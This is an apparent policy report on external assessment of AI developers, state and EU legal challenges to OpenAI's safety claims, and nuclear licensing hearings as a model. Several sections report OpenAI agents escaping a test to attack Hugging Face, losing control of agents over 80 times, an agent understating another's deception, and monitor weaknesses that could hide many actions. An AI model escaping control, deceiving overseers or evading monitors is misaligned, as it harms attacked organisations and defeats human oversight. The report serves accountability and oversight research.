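Unlike the developer's employees, an outside assessor can criticise a model without risking a salary. But most of the evidence belongs to the developer, and their contract sets what the assessor may examine and publish. An assessor that rejects the terms can still test the public version of the model, but it won't see how the model behaved in training or inside the company.

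OpenAI describes three forms of outside testing. Some groups run their own evaluations in areas such as biosecurity, others review OpenAI's methods, and specialists try the model on real tasks from their fields. In 2026 the company also began admitting embedded assessors, which are outside organizations whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems or people.

### What the contract controls

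A contract can narrow a dispute in advance by limiting what the assessor is asked to review. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and alter. The company ran experiments to see whether someone could make the model dangerous by training it further, and METR reviewed them. OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations would be in scope, and METR (2025) called that scope "intentionally narrow". METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. A reviewer with this brief can object that the experiments were too weak to support the company's conclusion, but the brief didn't cover whether OpenAI should release a model that it can never recall.

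The contract also lets the developer control publication. METR reviewed gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. A month later, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had described its general practice in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Evaluators could freely publish findings from independent tests done after a model's release, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before it, and OpenAI had the final say on the contents of its system cards. A reader who finds no criticism in such a card can't tell whether the assessor had none or OpenAI left it out. METR did note the approval at the top of both posts.

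METR got better terms for a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, but had no editorial control over it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether redactions removed a vital part of the argument, but the statement doesn't cover anything that a company never showed METR.

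OpenAI has since tried to set general rules for this work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles, which include giving it time to fix findings before publication. The delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it, but it is a bad rule for a finding that a model isn't ready for release, because that finding loses most of its value if the model comes out first.

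### OpenAI's arrangements in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR and Redwood were also running a separate pilot of embedded assessment on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The table compares the investigation and the pilot with the two November agreements that have the most detailed public terms.

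| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people, six days on site | What the agents did and why, mostly from 7 to 13 July | A 91-page report, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR and Redwood pilot | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | A broad summary of a 61-page private report |
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
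| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A report on released models only |

The three investigators had far too little time to read the evidence themselves. OpenAI first offered them two days and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file.

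Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a minor part in the incident. One of these agents failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When they asked a second agent to check the first one's analysis, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem. They found no specific evidence that either was deliberately playing down the deception. But an assessor who suspects a company's model of misconduct would normally want a different model to read the evidence.

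*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) formally covers 26 June to 13 July. It excludes earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. A commenter on the LessWrong edition complained that the investigators also had to keep to seven questions, and so couldn't ask whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern. This is a serious limit, because a detailed account of one week's misbehaviour is good evidence of what agents can do but doesn't show how often they do it.

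The pilot gave assessors more access to OpenAI's systems. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring, as reported in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

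The assessors had weaker publication rights than the investigators, however. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A full description of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it, which is a good reason to keep the details private. But it doesn't explain why the assessors couldn't say how much OpenAI had removed. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

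The November agreements allow more time. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in 24 person-months, compared with about six weeks for the two researchers in the pilot. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour OpenAI did not intend, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR chooses its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi.

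Goodfire's agreement is the least like an independent assessment. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but assessing a potential buyer is still awkward.

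Transluce's terms are the easiest to examine because it published them, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They can also see selected evaluations, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

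OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The Hugging Face investigators also took no payment, and OpenAI paid for their computing, which they valued at about $400,000. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the developer but leaves a stronger one, because OpenAI can decline to invite a harsh critic back. A commenter on the Hugging Face report raised this objection, which no single contract can fully resolve.

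Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it discovered that OpenAI's tests catch deception in released models but miss it in an unreleased one, the public would learn only about the tests that worked. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions there too. OpenAI's board can reverse a release. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and outsiders who can't see the complete findings couldn't judge whether it had dealt with the problem properly.

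### What employees may tell an assessor

Documents contain only what a company chose to write down, so an assessor usually has to talk to staff to learn which test everyone distrusts or which warning nobody followed up. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo talks to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

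Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning that OpenAI confirms it in a statement, or if Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs. If it found one, it would not need OpenAI's confirmation. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee who misremembers, and it protects readers from relying on one person's recollection, which is weak evidence. But it works badly when the employee is right and only OpenAI holds the proof. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, readers would learn of the refusal but perhaps not what the claim was.

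The conditions are hardest on an employee who wants to raise a concern without her employer knowing. If she isn't on the list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI. California's SB 53 wouldn't clearly help her, because it doesn't protect reports to outside assessors. She would be safer going to the state's attorney general, but that office may understand the evidence less well.

Apollo secured some useful protections. OpenAI may withhold or redact information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot. That right lets an assessor warn readers that a reassuring conclusion has weak support, even when it can't show them the missing evidence.

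### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read staff messages on the company's internal Slack. An assessor who has to request each document must already know that it exists, but staff arguments on Slack might reveal a problem she hadn't thought to ask about.

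Three safety researchers made similar criticisms shortly after OpenAI fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a collaboration with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but anyone can compare the published terms with Altman's promise, and the comparison supports their criticism.

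OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The best argument for restrictions is that assessors work for several competitors. METR also reviews Anthropic, so its staff could accidentally pass secrets between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address this risk directly, as do company devices that stay in the building. The risk of leaks is a weaker reason to exclude whole subjects from assessments. thezvi notes that none of the four agreements covers whether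 OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what auditors would check under the Illinois bill. Checking this would probably expose fewer trade secrets than studying the company's largest training run.

"Employee-like" is also a loose standard, because employees can't see everything. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't query the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. In October, METR proposed a more precise test, which Mother Jones quoted. Ideally, independent experimenters would get the code and infrastructure access that an employee studying similar questions typically has. By this test, an assessor of OpenAI's monitoring would need access to the monitoring team's Slack channels, but not to every channel in the company.

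### Disagreeing with a developer's risk report

Anthropic's September pledge built on an existing practice in which the company writes a risk report and METR publishes a review. METR's *Featured Research* lists three such reviews. The first, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage, the danger that a model will deliberately undermine the people it works for. The second, in March 2026, covered the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and the third, in May, covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In March, METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents.

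A published review has an advantage over comments inside a system card because readers can compare the developer's argument with the criticism. It also gives the assessor a specific text to dispute. An assessor who only runs tests may find something alarming without knowing whether the developer had already accounted for it.

In METR's sharpest public disagreement with Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra claimed that the company's AI research had sped up enough to cross a threshold in Anthropic's own safety framework. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the data it needed to disagree. But Anthropic also decides how the framework applies, so Cotra's reading did not by itself oblige the company to act.

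An assessor can also refuse to give an opinion. On 5 February 2026, Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was better able to sabotage AI research than earlier models. *Scheming research*, also by Apollo, gives only one finding for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same day: "We declined to provide any formal assessment". Declining doesn't mean that the assessor found the model unsafe, but it prevents the developer from citing the assessor's approval. Apollo's refusal didn't prevent the release of Opus 4.6, because no rule made the release depend on Apollo.

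The METR and Redwood pilot had the clearest practical effect, since OpenAI reported fixing the weaknesses they found. This kind of criticism is the easiest for a company to accept, because an engineer can reproduce and repair a security flaw without anyone conceding that a model should not have been released. Cotra's criticism was harder to accept because doing so would have meant accepting the duties that come with the threshold.

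Competitors can also be assessors. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic used an agent built on its own Claude model to run thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. Anthropic was not acutely worried that any of them would commit serious sabotage or escape control. For every model except o3, it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

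A rival developer has the staff and computing power to run such tests and doesn't need the other company's fees. It has a commercial interest in finding faults, but it also knows that the other company is testing its models in return and will publish too. Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models couldn't influence the decision to release them, because they had already been in use for some time. Anthropic took that period of use as evidence that major surprises were now unlikely.

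### Risk cases

In most of these arrangements, the developer makes the argument and the assessor comments on it. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), proposed giving the critic a more equal role, in a process they compared to putting the AI system on trial. A separate team would write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and a regulator would read it alongside the developer's safety case before deciding.

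A reviewer who starts from a safety case tends to check the claims it contains. A developer can make every claim accurately and still leave out the way the system is most likely to cause harm. A reviewer whose job is to argue that the system is dangerous has to look for harms the safety case leaves out.

Apollo's assessment shows what a risk case might attack. It will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
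2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

If a critic disproved the first claim, that would be worrying, but OpenAI could reply that it would still catch any attempt at subversion. Disproving the fourth would do more damage, because the evidence for the second and third depends on OpenAI being able to recognise subversion. If it can't, the fact that it hasn't seen any is weak evidence.

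Suppose a model makes five attempts and the monitoring system catches each one with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that the monitor misses all five is (1 − *d*)^5. If *d* is 50%, that chance is about 3%, so a clean record would be strong evidence that there were no attempts. If *d* is 5%, the chance is 77%, and a clean record is very weak evidence. A model that found one reliable way around the monitor could hide every attempt the same way. The METR and Redwood pilot found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of actions. A good risk case would start with that weakness, and the developer would have to prove that the fix works.

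Whoever writes a risk case would need the same evidence as whoever writes the safety case, and a right to it that the developer couldn't withdraw. Otherwise the developer would choose what evidence its opponent could use, as OpenAI largely does under the November agreements. The risk case writer would also need an income that didn't depend on the developer's goodwill, and enough time before release for the risk case to affect the decision.

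The EU's AI Office is the most plausible reader of a risk case because it can demand documents from a developer. It doesn't approve releases in advance, but it could use a risk case when deciding whether to investigate or restrict a model already on the market. In the United States, a risk case would currently go to the developer's own leadership or board.

Anybody can write a frightening story about a new technology, and a regulator who gives it as much weight as years of testing may block useful products. The regulator could reduce this problem by holding both sides to the same standard. If it has said what level of risk is acceptable, a critic must explain how the harm would happen and give evidence that it is likely enough to exceed that level. The regulator should also publish its reasons for preferring one argument to the other, so that people can check after an incident which argument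 missed something.

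## Complaints to public authorities about a developer's safety claims

Someone with no contract with a developer can still complain about it to a public authority. She doesn't need anyone's permission, and the authority may be able to demand documents that the developer would never show her. But she usually can't make the authority act. This is true under both California's frontier safety law, SB 53, and the EU's AI Act.

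### How SB 53 makes a safety framework binding

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for their most capable models. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from its internal use of models.

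Under the law, the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can then hold it to them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, summed up the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A company can change its plan but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

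A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but those stay confidential. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security if it explains what kind of information it removed and why.

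A large developer can be fined if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A late change to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

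Another late change exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework may have a defence against the charge of misleading people, but it has no such defence against the charge of breaking the framework.

Under California's SB 53, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so one challenger can't read what another has submitted. Breaking a promise in a developer's safety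 framework isn't in itself a critical safety incident. Someone who notices a broken promise can write to the attorney general or go to the press, but can't sue the developer under SB 53.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53, California's AI safety law. The group claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that a High rating requires (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against harmful behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research.

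OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed the model lacked this ability. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

Four passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bear on the dispute.

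| Passage | Content | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning autonomy | Midas Project |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | Warns that a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | Requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area | Unclear, since it could cover every High model or only autonomous ones |
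| Arguments that safeguards are sufficient | Includes the argument that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously | Midas Project |

OpenAI's reading has some basis. A safeguard exists to reduce a risk, and the only risk the cybersecurity entry lists from a misaligned model involves autonomy. If the model can't act alone for long, there might be no such risk for the safeguard to reduce.

But the framework already lets OpenAI argue in a safeguards report that a model is too limited to cause severe harm by itself, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI can therefore use a model's lack of autonomy to meet the requirement, but not to skip it. OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report, because the monitoring didn't check the model's actions in real time and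 so couldn't prevent harm.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, gives the same interpretation and was published long before anyone had a stake in this dispute, though it includes the word "probably", which suggests that the text wasn't perfectly clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, said that the requirement didn't look ambiguous to him.

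The possible breach lies in OpenAI's own use of the model, not its release to the public, because the disputed line requires safeguards for large-scale *internal* deployment. OpenAI certainly used the model internally. The Codex team had early versions debug the model's training and manage its deployment, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. But the framework's table gives no number for "large-scale".

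Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the evidence on that conflicted. OpenAI had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on expert judgement and substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. On one version, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, up from 64% for its predecessor. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

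Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. The model often made a promising start but couldn't adapt when its early assumptions were wrong. This is the best evidence for OpenAI, because the framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to complete a serious attack alone, and a model can work for 30 hours without completing one. But the result comes from one set of scenarios, and better prompting might have improved the model's performance.

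*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* points out that OpenAI handled doubt inconsistently. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. It also couldn't confidently rule out long-range autonomy, yet it assumed the model lacked that ability. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation of the requirement.

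The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not publicly said which reading is right.

Nobody has settled who decides what an unclear framework means, and SB 53 has no rule for it. A court might interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, or it might accept the company's explanation of what it meant. If courts always accepted that explanation, a developer could escape a promise by calling it ambiguous after releasing a model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, as SB 53 would have allowed.

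*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* agrees that OpenAI appears to have broken the law, but objects that the law punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being open about not meeting them. A company with a vaguer framework would have had no specific commitments to violate. This gives every developer a reason to remove specific promises, though SB 53 at least requires developers to do so publicly and give reasons. The post also argues that avoiding a fine of a few million dollars would not be worth delaying such a release by even a day.

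### The attorneys general's letter

The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Johnston pointed out that the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had clearly shown the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said was missing in February. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked. The attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had been autonomous, because other models carried it out. But OpenAI could no longer give the reason it gave in February for leaving out the safeguards.

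Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, also quotes several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported them but saw room for dispute. One version of the threshold requires a model to exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack might not have involved the most severe ones. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical.

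On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. California was not among them. The letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her colleagues warned that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. It made three main requests:

1. OpenAI should preserve 11 categories of documents, including records of earlier incidents and of any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing.
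2. It should make sure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing.
3. It should stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced, complex attacks, until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

The letter relied on press reports and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, so the officials knew little at that stage that wasn't already public. It wasn't a court order, but its request to preserve documents was still useful, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence it should have kept.

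The request to stop testing is harder to judge. These evaluations had just caused a real attack, so the officials had good reason to want OpenAI to prove that it could contain them. But OpenAI also uses such tests to find out whether a model is High or Critical. A long halt would remove the danger from the tests, but unless OpenAI also stopped developing the models, it would be harder to tell how dangerous they were.

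Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change could burden smaller competitors but might also be necessary. The proposal addresses a gap in SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use but doesn't prescribe any particular monitoring.

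### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, in what Reuters described as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

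IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a direct claim for penalties under SB 53.

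According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. To assess this allegation of deception, a judge can compare the assurances with the company's records and doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI can answer by showing that it had the controls it described.

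California's nuisance claim disputes a safety judgement. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. OpenAI had weighed the dangers of its tests against their benefits, and the state is asking a judge to weigh them again. The judge would need expert evidence on what precautions a safe test requires.

The allegation about unauthorised access is only partly a question of fact. Evidence can establish whether agents entered a system, and OpenAI has admitted that they did in the case of Hugging Face. But whether the company acted unfairly depends partly on what precautions it should have taken.

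The lawsuit is about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them. It does not directly challenge a rating under the Preparedness Framework, so a victory for California might leave the February dispute unresolved.

The state's investigation produced evidence that no ordinary complainant could have obtained. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't mean there were 80 cyberattacks. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so even an official with a subpoena may not know the full extent of the problem. The office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

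California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop violating the law and to test its models safely. It also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property gained through unfair competition, and pay civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

How the court counts violations could matter more than the rate. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be:

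80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted a hypothetical one million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. A court order could matter more than either sum, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. If other developers face the same problem, that might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable. But the comparison is a weak answer to the charge of deception, which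 depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests.

When the state filed the suit, no court had ruled on any of its claims. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, but those cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives two groups the right to complain. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products already on sale. Complainants don't have to show that the system harmed them. The article doesn't specify what form a complaint must take or what it must contain, but a complaint is easier to pursue if it identifies the system, the rule allegedly broken and the evidence.

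The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The Act doesn't require it to investigate every complaint or to give the complainant a decision by a fixed date. EU data protection law, by contrast, requires a regulator to investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent, and lets the complainant go to court if she hears nothing about its progress or outcome within three months.

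Good evidence can narrow an authority's discretion. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. A parent who sends a regulator months of her son's conversations with a chatbot is more likely to trigger that duty than one who writes only that chatbots are dangerous.

Article 85 is less useful for disputes about the models behind those products. National authorities mainly oversee AI systems, while only the European Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers. Someone who thinks OpenAI's assessment of a model's systemic risks is inadequate would therefore write to the Commission's AI Office, which accepts complaints from the public. Most high-risk rules are delayed until December 2027, which also limits what people can complain about now, but the Act's bans on certain practices,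 such as some kinds of harmful manipulation, already apply.

Article 89 gives a separate right to "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on a general-purpose model. Such a company can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has infringed the Act. It must give reasons and include:

- the developer's point of contact;
- the relevant facts, the provisions concerned and why it believes the developer broke them;
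- any other information it considers relevant, including evidence it has gathered itself.

Suppose a firm builds a tool for hospitals and finds that the underlying model makes far more mistakes about drug doses than its documentation suggests. The firm can compare its own results with the documentation because the Act requires developers to tell downstream providers about a model's capabilities and limitations. A hospital that only uses the finished tool cannot complain under Article 89, but it can still complain under Article 85.

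The Commission doesn't have to investigate the firm's complaint. The firm also has a commercial reason not to complain, since its product depends on the developer it would be accusing. Both rights have applied only since 2 August 2026, and neither has led to a well-known case yet.

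## Public hearings before a licence is granted

The developers in these complaints had already put their models to use. A licensing system lets opponents object before the public is exposed to the risk. Neighbours of a planned American nuclear plant, for example, can demand a hearing on whether it should be built. When San Francisco tried to stop two companies from expanding their driverless taxi services in 2023, the procedure let the city speak but gave it no such hearing.

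### Getting a nuclear hearing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must grant a hearing to anyone "whose interest may be affected" by a licence. Under the NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions*, a petitioner needs standing and at least one admissible contention (a specific objection to the application).

Neighbours can establish standing fairly easily. The NRC presumes that anyone who lives within 50 miles of a proposed reactor, or is often there, could be harmed by a release of radioactive material. Some companies have argued that accidents are too unlikely to justify this presumption. According to the NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, a licensing board answered in 2009 that the only estimate of accident risk available when petitioners file is the company's own, so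 the companies' argument would require a neighbour to refute the safety analysis before she was allowed to dispute it.

An engineer who lives 500 miles away might know more about reactors than any of the neighbours. A board can admit her to a hearing if she would help it reach a sound decision, but only if someone else has already established standing and raised an admissible contention.

The contention is usually the harder part. The petitioner must:

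1. state the specific issue of law or fact she wants to dispute;
2. briefly explain the basis for it;
3. show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding;
4. show that it matters to a finding the NRC has to make;
5. give the facts or expert opinions that support it;
6. show a genuine dispute with the company, by pointing to the passage of the application that is wrong or to what is missing.

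She can't normally use the hearing to attack the NRC's general rules, such as its assumptions about low doses of radiation.

A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board rules on all this and presides over any hearing. One member is qualified to run legal proceedings, and the other two usually have technical backgrounds, so a board is better equipped than most courts to follow an argument about reactor physics. But the board is part of the NRC, and the commissioners who head the agency can overturn the board's decisions.

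### The Long Mott reactors

A dispute in Texas shows how much work a petition takes. In March 2025 Long Mott Energy applied to build four gas-cooled reactors in Calhoun County. The NRC invited hearing requests on 10 June, and San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, an environmental group, filed four contentions on 11 August. The group had also asked for sensitive parts of the application, which it received in late July under a protective order and used for a fifth contention. Few challengers of AI models have a comparable right to see a developer's confidential documents.

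The company argued that the group had neither standing nor an admissible contention. The NRC's staff disagreed and thought narrow parts of three contentions could go forward. The company then added information to its application on fuel testing, spent fuel storage and flooding, and the staff withdrew some of their support. The group filed three motions in December alone to amend its contentions or add new ones.

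The NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026) gives the board's decision of 22 January. The board granted the group standing under the 50-mile presumption, although it had some sympathy with the company's view that 50 miles was too far for this type of reactor. It admitted part of one contention, that the company had not shown it had the money to build and run the plant. It rejected the objections to the reactors' containment and to the environmental report, and also the fifth contention.

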